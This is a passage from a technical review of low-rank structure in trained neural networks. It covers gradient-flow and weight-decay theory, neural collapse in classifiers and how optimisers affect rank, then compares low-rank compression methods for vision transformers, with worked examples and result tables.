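Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, obtain a positive result for networks that end in several linear layers with no ReLU between them. The part before these layers can be almost any ReLU network. Under gradient flow, neighbouring linear layers conserve the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which is zero in the balanced networks of the earlier theory. With a single output, the last matrix is one row and has rank one. Each of the other final matrices can then depart from rank one only by an amount that the starting weights determine:

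‖W‖² − σ₁² ≤ D

Here the norm is the Frobenius norm, σ₁ is the largest singular value and D is a constant. When a network can separate two classes perfectly, its weights keep growing under the logistic loss, and D becomes negligible relative to the squared norm. With D = 5, σ₁² is at least half of the squared norm when the squared norm is 10, and at least 99.5% of it when the squared norm is 1,000.

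The proof assumes that the weights eventually stop changing sign, and it covers only networks with one output. Most image classifiers have one linear layer at the end, and VGG's three fully connected layers have ReLU between them. Le and Jegelka prove that the conservation law generally fails for whole ReLU layers. It holds only for groups of units that are active on every training image.

### The smallest weights that fit the data

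Weight decay favours small weights, and Timor and colleagues show that in very deep ReLU networks the smallest weights that fit the data have low stable rank. Suppose that a network with k layers fits the training data exactly, and that each of its weight matrices has a Frobenius norm of at most C. Among all deeper networks with k′ layers that also fit, take the one with the smallest total squared weights. For a task with a single non-negative output, the average over its layers of σ₁/‖W‖ is at least

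(1/C)^(k/k′)

This ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one, and the stable rank is the inverse of its square. With C = 10 and k = 2, the average ratio across the layers of a four-layer network is at least 0.32, so the stable rank is at most 10 if all layers have the same ratio. With 20 layers, the average is at least 0.79, and the stable rank is at most 1.6 under the same assumption.

The proof builds a deep network from the shallow one by scaling down its layers and adding a long chain of layers with one active unit each. This network has a small sum of squared Frobenius norms, and the sum for the smallest solution can be no larger. But the output must still reach a size of at least 1, so the largest singular values (σ₁) of the layers cannot all be small. The Frobenius norm of a typical layer must therefore be close to its σ₁.

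For two-class problems, the stable rank approaches about 2 instead of 1 as depth grows. The score can be positive or negative, and ReLU passes only positive numbers, so each layer needs two units to carry it.

These results concern the best possible solution, which training may not find. They also cover only fully connected networks with one output. Even if they extended to image classifiers, a low stable rank would not guarantee that truncation works.

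### After training has settled

Weight decay makes the difference that Le and Jegelka study shrink exponentially instead of staying constant, so a linear network can approach rank one without its weights growing forever. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) prove that if a deep linear network with one output converges under gradient descent with weight decay, every matrix before the last has rank one. The proof uses the balance between decay and gradient at the end of training, so it doesn't need small batches.

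For nonlinear networks with K layers and training loss L, they prove that the average of σ₁/‖W‖ is at least

√(λ / L^(1/2 − 1/K))

The formula gives a higher minimum for stronger decay, but it guarantees little at common settings. With three layers, λ = 0.0001 and a loss of 0.01, the average must be at least 0.015, but every 1,000 × 1,000 matrix already has a ratio of at least 0.032. In a test on artificial data, the average ratio in a network with two hidden layers of ten units rose with λ, even when the network still made many mistakes. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori define stable rank without squaring the norms, so a stable rank of 5 in their plots is 25 under the usual definition.

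Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, claim a much stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, one output and squared error. They prove that the first weight matrix has rank at most two if the gradient, including the decay term, is zero for every possible batch of a given size. If the decay strength is the same for every image, as in ordinary training, the rank is at most one.

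The proof compares two batches that differ in a single image. Since both gradients are zero, the two images that differ must contribute the same matrix. This holds for any pair of images, so every image contributes the same rank-one matrix, and W is a multiple of it.

The assumption is very restrictive because each image's contribution is an outer product with the image itself as one factor. Two images that are not multiples of each other can contribute the same matrix only if that matrix is zero, and then W is zero too. For a realistic set of images, the exact theorem therefore applies only to a network whose first-layer weights are all zero.

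Chen and colleagues also prove a version for batch gradients with norms of at most ε. If the decay strength d is constant, W is within 2Bε/d of a matrix of rank one. In their MNIST test, most batch gradients had norms of 50 or less, and the largest was 92. With ε = 50, B = 64 and their strongest decay, d = 1, the bound is 6,400. The random starting matrix had a norm of only about 256, so it already met this bound, which therefore guarantees nothing about the effect of training.

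The measurements are more informative than the theorem. The network had 32,768 hidden units and was trained on 9,000 images to predict each digit as a number. As the decay strength rose from 0.00001 to 1, the stable rank of the first weight matrix fell from 600 to about 1. A random matrix of the same shape has a stable rank of about 590, so the weakest decay barely changed the rank. Over the whole run, it shrank the starting weights by only about 0.02%, while the strongest decay removed them almost completely. In a similar test on house prices, the stable rank depended only weakly on the batch size. Both results suggest that weight decay lowers the rank mainly by removing the random starting weights, whatever the batch size.

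### Attention layers

Weight decay can also lower the rank in attention layers. The query and key matrices act only through their product, like the factors of a factorised layer. By the inequality from Khodak and colleagues, ordinary decay on the two matrices favours a small sum of singular values in their product, at any batch size. The same holds for the value and output matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, by Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, studies this effect. The correspondence is not exact for AdamW, because its decay is not equivalent to a penalty on squared weights.

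### Other optimisers

The argument of Galanti and colleagues doesn't apply to Adam or AdamW, because these optimizers rescale each weight's step separately, which can raise the rank of an update. For example, a 2 × 2 gradient with every entry equal to 1 has rank one. Dividing its rows entry by entry by (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which form a matrix of rank two. Galanti and colleagues trained their vision transformer with stochastic gradient descent, so their results for it may not apply to one trained with Adam or AdamW, as is usual.

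Muon, a newer optimiser, averages recent gradients and then sets all nonzero singular values of the average to one. The weights therefore move as far along the weakest of these directions as along the strongest. If Muon used only the current batch, its updates would have the same rank as those of stochastic gradient descent, so the same bound would apply. Any difference in the trained weights would then have to come from how evenly each update is spread over its directions, which the bound does not depend on.

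In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Muon, Adam and stochastic gradient descent on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data and a small vision transformer for 300, tuning each optimiser in the same way. Muon consistently gave features with a higher effective rank. They also proved that it does so in a simplified one-layer classification problem, but neither result determines the rank of the weights.

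*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) measures the ranks of the weight matrices in networks that classify three-dimensional shapes instead of photographs. In all three architectures, most layers had higher stable and effective ranks when trained with Muon than with Adam.

Andriianov and colleagues found the same tendency in language models trained with equal weight decay. Muon and SOAP, which both treat each weight matrix as a whole, gave higher effective ranks than the other optimisers, whose results were similar. When they added a penalty that favours low rank, they could not lower the rank substantially under Muon without a steep rise in the loss.

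## Explanations from the clustering of images by class (2020 to 2026)

The small-batch argument does not account for similarity between the gradients for different images. These gradients can be very similar if the network treats all images of a class alike. Classifiers trained for long enough often do this, which can limit the rank of their late layers to about K, where K is the number of classes.

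### One point per class

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image benchmarks, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this terminal phase, the features entering the label layer moved towards a rigid arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

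- The features of all training images in a class converge to one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all features, become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle.
- Each row of the label layer's weight matrix becomes proportional to the mean of its class.
- The network's decision becomes the same as picking the class with the nearest mean.

With equally many images per class, the K centred class means add up to zero. The last one is therefore minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most K − 1 directions. The same fact fixes the angle. If K vectors of length one add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c, then the squared length of their sum gives 0 = K + K(K − 1)c, so

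c = −1/(K − 1)

When features have fully collapsed, the angle between any two centred class means is 120° for three classes, 96.4° for ten and 90.06° for a thousand. For K classes, the matrix of centred class means has K − 1 equal singular values and one that is zero. Adding the overall mean back adds at most one dimension, so the features span at most K dimensions.

Collapse makes the label layer hard to compress. Its matrix has only K rows, and its K − 1 nonzero singular values are equal, so none is small enough to drop. A collapsed 1,000 × 2,048 label layer, the size in ResNet-50, would have rank 999, above its break-even rank of 671. Collapse can explain low-rank weights only if it also occurs in earlier layers.

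Neural collapse describes the features of training images and may not hold for new images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) showed that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. They also found several settings in which more collapse on the training images coincided with worse test performance.

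### Clustering before the last layer

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) found some degree of collapse in most hidden layers, typically more in later ones. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) is more useful for the question of rank because it also measured the weights.

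The experiments used fully connected networks with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, convolutional networks with 20 layers of 128 channels, and ResNets. The networks were trained on images of handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. Training used squared error, momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005, typically for 350 passes through the data. At each layer, the paper measured the share of the features' total variance that came from differences within classes. This share fell below about 0.2 at some layer and stayed there in all later layers. The paper calls the layers below this threshold collapsed.

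In the collapsed layers of the fully connected networks and ResNets, the K largest singular values of the weight matrix were close to each other and much larger than the rest. The corresponding input directions lined up with the class means. Earlier layers had nearly full rank. The plain convolutional networks showed the same pattern less clearly.

The spectrum drops near the number of classes in ordinary training with an ordinary amount of weight decay, but this isn't universal. While looking for good training settings, Rangamani and colleagues found two convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on clothing images, in which the variance within classes stayed high until the last layer. They don't know why these networks differed.

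One of their experiments looks like a test of low rank but isn't. In the ten-layer fully connected network, they fixed layers 7 to 10 before training and trained only the layers below, and accuracy on digits and clothing did not suffer. Fixing layers further down did reduce it. Apart from the label layer, though, each fixed matrix was

√(H/(H − 1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/H)

where H = 1,024 is the width, I the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones. This matrix subtracts the average from its input and stretches the result by 0.05%. It has 1,023 equal singular values. The late layers evidently had little left to learn, but what replaced them was almost full rank.

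### From clusters to low-rank weights

Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, connect the clusters to the weights through weight decay. W stops changing when the decay and the gradient cancel:

λW = −G

where G is the gradient of the loss, averaged over all training images. At such a point W has exactly the rank of G. The gradient for one image has rank at most one in a fully connected layer, which by itself allows a rank as high as the number of images.

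Now suppose that all images of a class have the same features at some layer j. Everything the network computes from layer j onwards is then the same for all of them. They have the same label as well, so they also contribute the same matrix to the gradient of every later layer. The average over all images becomes

G = π₁δ₁h₁ᵀ + π₂δ₂h₂ᵀ + … + π_K δ_K h_Kᵀ

where π_k is the share of images in class k, h_k is their common input to the layer, and δ_k is how fast their loss rises with each of the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity. This sum has K terms, so G has rank at most K, and so does W. For ten classes, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would need about 82,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

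In real clusters, the images' features vary around the mean. Zangrando and colleagues replace each image's features with the mean of its cluster and ask how much this changes the gradient. The change has one part proportional to the difference between the image's features and the mean, and a remainder that depends on the squared distance between them. The differences within a cluster average to zero, so only the remainder contributes to the average change.

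Their measure of the squared distances is the total cluster variation. Sort the N training images into at most K groups and compute

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖(zᵢ, yᵢ) − (mean of its group)‖²

where zᵢ is the image's feature vector at layer j and yᵢ its label, written as a vector. The total cluster variation TCV_K(j) is the smallest value that any grouping achieves. The groups don't have to be the classes, and K can be any number up to N. Theorem 3.5 then states that, wherever training has settled, the Frobenius distance from the weight matrix of layer l to the nearest matrix of rank at most K is no more than

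(M/λ) · TCV_K(j)

for every earlier layer j. M is the largest second derivative of the layer's gradient with respect to the features and labels at layer j, over the region that the training images span.

This is a more promising route to low rank than counting gradients, because the bound goes to zero as the clusters tighten. It also doesn't require the class means to be at equal angles. But the theorem doesn't limit M, which depends on the trained weights of all the layers after j and could be large. Since those weights change with λ, the formula doesn't prove that stronger decay lowers the rank.

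Dividing by λ weakens the bound further, since at λ = 0.0005 it multiplies the cluster variation by 2,000. A layer that counts as collapsed under the 0.2 threshold of Rangamani and colleagues could easily have clusters too loose for the bound to be informative. The smoothness condition also rules out ReLU, except when the collapse is exact.

### How far the tests go

In the first experiment, Zangrando and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network on artificial data drawn from ten clouds of points, one per class. They varied the width of the clouds and the strength of the weight decay, and measured the share of each weight matrix's squared size that lay beyond its ten largest singular values. When the clouds were narrow enough, this share was practically zero at every decay strength they tried. Stronger decay also reduced the share.

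This agrees with the theorem, but the data were already clustered before training. It is harder to determine whether training produces such clusters for photographs.

Zangrando and colleagues address that question with a second theorem. It concerns networks that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible total of squared weights, not counting the first layer. Under several constraints, every such network has fully collapsed features in all its hidden layers. One constraint requires the first layer to have as many units as there are training images, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Another requires the features to have a rank, before the nonlinearity, of at least the number of classes. They point out that without this rank constraint, the network with the smallest total either collapses or has a layer of even lower rank.

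They also prove that a path leads from almost any network that fits the data to a collapsed one, and that the sum of the squared weights falls along this path. The proof requires every hidden layer to have as many units as there are images, and gradient descent may not follow the path.

The experiments for these two results used 200 of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits and tanh networks with 200 units per hidden layer. In a five-layer network, the singular values of the features approached the predicted ones as the penalty on the first layer went to zero. With ten layers, the cluster variation fell to practically zero from all 100 random starts, and the ranks ended close to ten. Because there were as many units as images, the first layer could map each image almost anywhere, so these experiments provide little evidence about classifiers trained on 50,000 or a million images.

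More realistic evidence that weight decay matters comes from networks that predict numbers instead of classes. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained ResNets to estimate a person's age from a photograph, and speed and steering angle from simulated road scenes. In the late layers, the features lay mostly in as many directions as there were numbers to predict, one for age and two for driving. This happened only when training included weight decay. The rank seems to follow from what the network must output, with the number of classes as one case.

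### Solutions with fewer directions than classes

K class means can be told apart in fewer than K − 1 directions, and weight decay may favour that. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) uses the deep unconstrained features model, a standard tool in this literature, which covers the last L layers of a network and assumes that the earlier layers can produce any features. Training optimises these features and the L weight matrices together, using squared error and a decay penalty on both.

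The penalty depends on depth in a way that extends the inequality of Khodak and colleagues for two factors. If L matrices multiply to X, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is proportional to

s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + s₃^(2/L) + …

where the s's are the singular values of X. For L = 2 this is the nuclear norm, and as L grows it approaches a count of the nonzero singular values. Compare ten singular values of 1 with five singular values of 2. Both cost the same with two matrices. With four matrices the five larger values are 29% cheaper, and with ten they are 43% cheaper.

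Súkeník and colleagues turn this into an explicit solution that beats full collapse and, for ten classes, needs only rank five in the middle layers. Five hidden directions form ten pairs, one for each class. Each class mean is positive along the two directions in its pair and zero along the other three. The next layer has a unit for each pair, with weight −1 on that pair's two directions and +1 on the other three. Up to scale, the unit outputs −2 for its own class, 0 for the six classes that share one direction with it, and 2 for the three that share none. ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The 10 × 10 table of outputs then has full rank, so the label layer can still separate all ten classes.

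This kind of solution has a provably lower loss than full collapse with at least six classes and four layers, or with ten classes and three layers. Its rank grows only like the square root of 2K, where K is the number of classes, and would be 45 for 990 classes.

The images of a class still map to a single point before the label layer in every optimal solution, but the class means are no longer equally spaced. This doesn't contradict the bound of Zangrando and colleagues, which is an upper limit on the rank, but it means that K may overestimate the rank.

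Gradient descent found such solutions in practice. The last three rows below come from a ResNet-20 with a fully connected ReLU head:

| Model with ten classes | What the penalty covers | Rank of class means inside the head |
|---|---|---|
| Free features, 4 layers | features and weights | 5 to 8 |
| ResNet-20 with 4-layer head, CIFAR-10 | head and its input features | 5 to 6 |
| ResNet-20 with 5-layer head, CIFAR-10 | all weights | 8 to 9 |
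| ResNet-20 with 5-layer head, MNIST | all weights | 5 to 7 |

The results in the two bottom rows required weight decays of 0.08 and 0.04, which are 160 and 80 times the common value of 0.0005. With weak decay or wide layers, training the simplified model often ended in ordinary collapse, even though that solution has a higher loss.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, reach similar conclusions for cross-entropy and a head without nonlinearities. If weight decay is weak enough, at most two singular values of the best solution's normalised output remain significant in the limit of many layers, whatever the number of classes K. Two dimensions are enough because K points on a circle can each have their own best-matching direction.

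They also offer two reasons why networks collapse anyway. When weight decay is weak, a collapsed solution has no downhill direction to second order, so gradient descent can get stuck there. And as layers get wider, the number of ways to realise full collapse grows faster than the number for a low-rank solution. The second reason is a heuristic, since training doesn't necessarily find the more numerous kind of solution more often.

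### Depth without weight decay

This preference doesn't require weight decay. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) removes weight decay from the simplified model and keeps cross-entropy. The loss can then approach zero only if the weights grow without limit, so the important quantity is how large a score the network gets for a given size of weights.

Suppose that L + 1 matrices, counting the features as one, each have Frobenius norm 1 and r equal singular values. Each singular value is 1/√r, and if the matrices line up, their product has norm

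r^(−L/2)

Full collapse of ten classes has r = 9. A solution that separates the classes with r = 5 gets scores 1.3 times as large as full collapse does for L = 1, 2.4 times for L = 3 and 19 times for L = 10. Larger scores make the network more confident, which lowers the training loss, but the angles between classes are smaller. In the limit of infinite depth, the best solution of a restricted form spaces the class means evenly around a circle. Neighbouring classes would then be 36° apart, compared with 96° under full collapse.

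The order of learning also favors low rank. While the singular values of the output are near zero, they follow the growth law of deep linear networks, so large ones grow faster than small ones. Greater width weakens this effect. In a very wide network with small random weights, the output starts to grow at almost the same rate in all K − 1 directions, so the large singular values have hardly any early lead.

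Garrod and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-20 with a ReLU head, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took the average score vector for each class, arranged the ten vectors in a matrix and computed its effective rank. The rank was about 9 with the shallowest head, the value expected under full collapse. It fell as they added layers to the head, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose as they widened the head.

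Among 45 MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to generalise worse. The relationship was loose, and some networks with high effective rank also generalised poorly. The 45 networks differed in the depth and width of the head, so depth might have reduced accuracy for reasons unrelated to rank.

In the experiments of Galanti and colleagues, however, networks with lower-rank weights had slightly higher test accuracy. The two findings are compatible because they concern different directions. A weight matrix with hundreds of directions can lose most of them and still keep ten classes well apart, but going from nine output directions to five pushes the classes closer together.

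### Skip connections

All the low-rank alternatives above occur in plain stacks of layers, whereas ResNets and transformers add each block's output to its input. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that with this addition and normalisation between the blocks, the best solutions are instead close to full collapse, and they get closer as the number of blocks grows.

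This is probably because a plain layer has to carry every direction through its weights, which adds to the decay penalty, while a skip connection carries them without any penalty. With many blocks, each has to move the features only slightly. In the proof's limiting problem, only the label layer's weights still incur a penalty.

When the fully connected part of each block has two weight matrices, as in ordinary vision transformers, the proof requires the weight decay to approach zero as blocks are added. The proof describes the features at the end of the network and the label layer, but the rank of the matrices inside the blocks remains open.

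### Where clustering can limit the rank

Clustering by class best explains low rank in the late layers of networks with few classes. In the VGG networks that Garg and colleagues compressed, the late layers needed few directions for CIFAR-10 and more for CIFAR-100, which fits this explanation.

The inputs to early layers still differ from image to image within a class, and Rangamani and colleagues found nearly full-rank weights in those layers. The second convolution layer that Jaderberg and colleagues cut to rank 31 must therefore be compressible for a reason other than this clustering.

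Convolution and attention weaken the limit on rank even where the collapse is perfect. As in the small-batch argument, each image position counts separately, so K classes and m positions allow a rank of up to Km. For a late VGG-16 layer that covers 2 × 2 positions on CIFAR-10, the limit is 40, which is low for a matrix with 512 rows. For a base-size vision transformer with 196 tokens and ten classes, the limit is 1,960, which does not constrain most of its matrices because their rank cannot exceed 768.

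The argument mostly fails for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A rank limit of 1,000 has no effect on a matrix with 512 or 768 rows, because its rank is already below that. In VGG's 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank of 1,000 would halve the number of weights, but Denton and colleagues needed only rank 350 for a layer of that size. Collapse would also produce a sharp drop after the 1,000th singular value, but Martin and Mahoney found no clear edge in the spectra of AlexNet and VGG.

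Finally, the weights have to reach the point where λW = −G, and training stops long before that for many networks. After ten passes through CIFAR-10 using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128, the weights still include the random starting values at 82% of their original size.

On ImageNet, even Papyan and colleagues reached the terminal phase only by leaving out data augmentation, using fewer than half of the training images and making 300 passes through them. The extra training raised VGG's test accuracy from 47.3% to 50.1%, but lowered ResNet's from 65.4% to 64.5% and DenseNet's from 65.0% to 62.4%. ResNet and DenseNet were therefore most accurate before their clusters had finished tightening.

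## Compressing vision transformers and other current classifiers (2022 to 2026)

Class clusters put almost no limit on the rank of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and simply truncating such a network can sharply reduce its accuracy. When González-Martínez and Liu truncated the layers of an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16, except the first and last, to about half their weights, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 12.1%. Engineers now get much better results by using the data and the loss to choose which directions to keep, or by training the network further so that truncation does less damage.

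### Weighting by the data

Data-aware truncation minimises the same error as output matching did in 2014, ‖(W − W̃)A^(1/2)‖² in the Frobenius norm. Here W̃ is the replacement for a layer's weight matrix W, and A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x for a sample of images. Finding the best W̃ of rank k takes three steps:

1. Multiply W by A^(1/2), which stretches the directions that the inputs use most.
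2. Truncate the product to rank k.
3. Multiply by A^(−1/2) to undo the stretching. This leaves the rank unchanged.

If the inputs never use some direction, A has no inverse, so programs usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix first.

For example, let W have rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular values are 4 for the direction (1, 1) and 2 for the direction (1, −1). Plain truncation to rank 1 keeps the first and gives a matrix with both rows equal to (2, 2). Now suppose the two inputs nearly always have opposite signs, with a typical size of 2 along (1, −1) and 0.2 along (1, 1).

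| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.02, −1.98 | −1.98, 2.02 |
| A^(1/2) | 1.1, −0.9 | −0.9, 1.1 |
| WA^(1/2) | 2.4, −1.6 | −1.6, 2.4 |
| The same, truncated to rank 1 | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| Multiplied by A^(−1/2) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

For the typical input (1, −1), the original layer and the data-aware version both output (2, −2), while the plain version outputs (0, 0). The average squared error over all inputs is 16 for plain truncation and 0.64 for data-aware truncation.

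### Weighting by the loss

Some errors in a layer's output change the network's answer more than others. To account for this, Fisher-weighted methods estimate how much a change ΔW in the weights would raise the loss:

½ vec(ΔW)ᵀ F vec(ΔW)

Here vec lists all the entries of a matrix in one column. F, the Fisher matrix, is the average over images of vec(G)vec(G)ᵀ, where G is the gradient for one image. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a 3,072 × 768 layer it has 5.6 trillion entries. Since no program can store that, most methods replace F with a Kronecker product A ⊗ B, a large matrix built from a 768 × 768 matrix A for the inputs and a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix B for the outputs. The two together have about 10 million entries. The estimate becomes

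½ ‖B^(1/2) ΔW A^(1/2)‖²

and the same recipe works with one more multiplication: truncate B^(1/2)WA^(1/2), then undo both multiplications.

In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the loss is far more sensitive when both outputs rise together, so that B^(1/2) multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 10 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The weighted singular values change from 0.8 and 4 to 8 and 4, so Fisher weighting keeps (1, 1), which data-aware truncation dropped. Inputs rarely produce outputs along this direction, but errors along it raise the loss much more.

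### Which Fisher estimate works best

Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Approximation*, compared several ways of choosing A and B for vision transformers. The choice is difficult because a layer processes many tokens with the same weights. If xₜ is the input for token t and gₜ the gradient with respect to the layer's output there, the first-order effect of ΔW at that token is eₜ = gₜᵀΔWxₜ. The average squared effect on an image is then

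average of (Σₜ eₜ)² = Σₜ average of eₜ² + Σ_{t≠s} average of eₜeₛ

Some estimates keep the second sum, which links different tokens, and others drop it. They also differ in whether they treat a token's inputs and gradients as independent. Thoma and colleagues tested them on DeiT-B, which has an accuracy of 83.3% at full size. They cut the operations in every linear layer to 50%, with no fine-tuning:

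| Estimate | Links between tokens | Links between inputs and gradients | Similarity to F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFWSVD | kept | kept | 0.174 | 71.0% |
| Shampoo² | kept | kept | 0.166 | 77.2% |
| KFAC-reduce | kept | dropped | 0.129 | 67.0% |
| FACTS | dropped | kept | 0.128 | 77.5% |
| KFAC-expand | dropped | dropped | 0.119 | 75.9% |

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and F, so a perfect estimate would score 1. The accuracies don't rank in the same order as the similarities, and Thoma and colleagues conclude that a closer match to F doesn't guarantee better compression. But every similarity is below 0.18, so the test compares only poor matches and can't show how a good one would perform. GFWSVD was also numerically unstable, which may account for its low accuracy.

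FACTS is their own method. It uses

A = average of Σₜ ‖gₜ‖² xₜxₜᵀ and B = average of Σₜ ‖xₜ‖² gₜgₜᵀ

so a token counts more towards the input matrix if the loss is sensitive to the layer's output there. The derivation assumes that certain products across tokens average zero, although plots in the same study show clear links between tokens. Thoma and colleagues present the assumption as a useful simplification and leave open why it helps.

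They also compared FACTS with earlier compression methods on four networks, again keeping 50% of the operations in the linear layers. The four include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network made largely of linear layers, and MambaVision, which combines attention with another way of mixing tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | DeiT-B | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | MambaVision-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 83.3 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
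| Plain truncation | 66.8 | 11.7 | 19.7 | 69.5 |
| Data-aware truncation (SVD-LLM) | 75.0 | 60.1 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| FACTS | 77.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 72.3 |
| FACTS with rank search | 81.3 | 74.9 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

On Swin-B, FACTS beats the best earlier method by 5.8 points. The rank search adds another 9.0 points, but the result is still 10.2 points below the full network.

The new weighting accounts for only a small part of FACTS's gain over SVD-LLM. On DeiT-B, Shampoo² is 2.2 points more accurate than SVD-LLM, and FACTS is 2.5 points more accurate. On Swin-B at 60% of the operations, accuracy is 73.9% with SVD-LLM, 75.9% with Shampoo² and 76.6% with FACTS.

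All these methods need sample images, and the main tests used 16,384. In a separate test on DeiT-B with only 1,024 images, FACTS reached 73.7% accuracy, slightly below the 74.4% of FLAR-SVD, a data-aware method designed for small samples.

### Choosing ranks under a compute budget

The rank search, CoRS, treats the choice of ranks as an optimisation problem. If layer i has error eᵢ(kᵢ) and cost cᵢ(kᵢ) at rank kᵢ, the aim is to minimise

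e₁(k₁) + e₂(k₂) + … subject to c₁(k₁) + c₂(k₂) + … ≤ C

where C is the number of operations allowed. Idelbayev and Carreira-Perpiñán put a price on each operation instead, and measured error in the weights. CoRS measures how far the network's label probabilities move when the program truncates one layer and leaves the others whole.

Suppose two layers each use 10 units of memory or compute and must be compressed to 10 units in total. At 3, 5 and 7 units, the first has errors of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the second has errors of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Compressing both to 5 units gives a total error of 0.10. Compressing the first to 3 and the second to 7 lowers it to 0.07.

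CoRS measures the error at five compression levels per layer on 512 images and interpolates between them. A standard integer-programming solver then takes a few seconds to choose a level for each layer or leave it uncompressed. The solver finds the best combination according to these estimates, but the method assumes that the errors of separate layers add up, while in a real network an error in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

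Thoma and colleagues compared CoRS with older searches, using FACTS to truncate the layers in every case. They used a version of DeiT-B with 81.8% accuracy and cut its operations roughly in half:

| Search | Accuracy | Search time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal compression) | 71.5% | – |
| COMCAT | 76.2% | 40.0 |
| Azizi and colleagues | 78.1% | 0.1 |
| ASVD | 79.1% | 19.9 |
| FLAR-SVD | 79.2% | 52.7 |
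| CoRS | 79.8% | 6.6 |

Using any of these searches helps much more than choosing between FACTS and Shampoo². Azizi and colleagues' method uses only the singular values and takes seconds, yet it achieves most of the gain.

*LRCC* (Fontanari, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) varies the rank from token to token instead of fixing it for all of them. This is practical because the best data-aware approximation of rank k contains the best ones of all lower ranks, so a program can compute the factors once and use fewer of their columns when it needs a lower rank. A small router in each transformer block chooses among a few levels of compression, and training adjusts only the routers.

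They tested this only on language models. When Llama-2-7B was limited to an average of 90% of its weights per token, its accuracy averaged 62.7% across seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for the best fixed allocation and 66.6% for the full model. Five levels were enough for most of the benefit.

The method saves computation but not storage, because the factors for the highest level must stay in memory. Fontanari and colleagues showed a speedup only when the model generated text one token at a time. A vision transformer processes all its tokens together, and giving them different ranks would break up its large matrix multiplications, so the speedup may not carry over to images.

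### Faster truncation with random vectors

Exact singular value decompositions are slow for large matrices. *Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized Subspace Iteration* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) approximates them by multiplying the weight matrix W by k random vectors. Each product is a mixture of W's output directions, dominated by those with large singular values. If the singular values fall slowly, weaker directions still make up much of the mixture. Each further round multiplies by Wᵀ and then W, which reduces their share. After q rounds, including the first, a direction with singular value σ is scaled by σ^(2q−1). For singular values of 1 and 0.8, the ratio of these factors is 1.25 after one round and 4.8 after four.

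He tested the method without fine-tuning on Imagenette, a set of images from ten ImageNet classes:

| Rank kept | VGG19: weights left | 1 round | 4 rounds | ViT-B/32: weights left | 1 round | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 84% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| 40% | 58% | 75.0% | 81.5% | 68% | 16.8% | 77.2% |
| 20% | 36% | 59.3% | 78.6% | 51% | 0.1% | 6.4% |

The full networks had accuracies of 82.6% and 90.6%. Their predictions could still be any of the 1,000 labels, but results on ten classes give little evidence of how well a compressed network separates the other 990.

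VGG19 lost much less accuracy, as expected given its large fully connected layers, the only ones he compressed. The transformer's reported sizes match a calculation in which only the fully connected layers and the label layer shrink and the attention matrices stay whole. Plain truncation of the fully connected and label layers was therefore enough to destroy the transformer's accuracy.

The randomised method saves little time on networks of this size. An exact decomposition of VGG19's largest layer took 2.33 seconds on a GPU. Four randomised rounds at rank 200 were 51 times faster, but that saves only about two seconds, and the decomposition is done only once. The method is more useful for much larger models or for training procedures that truncate repeatedly.

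Pourkamali-Anaraki also proves that truncating the label layer to rank k changes each class probability by at most ½Rσₖ₊₁, where R is the largest possible norm of a feature vector. Since probabilities can't change by more than 1, the bound is informative when R = 20 only if σₖ₊₁ is below 0.1. It doesn't cover truncation of earlier layers.

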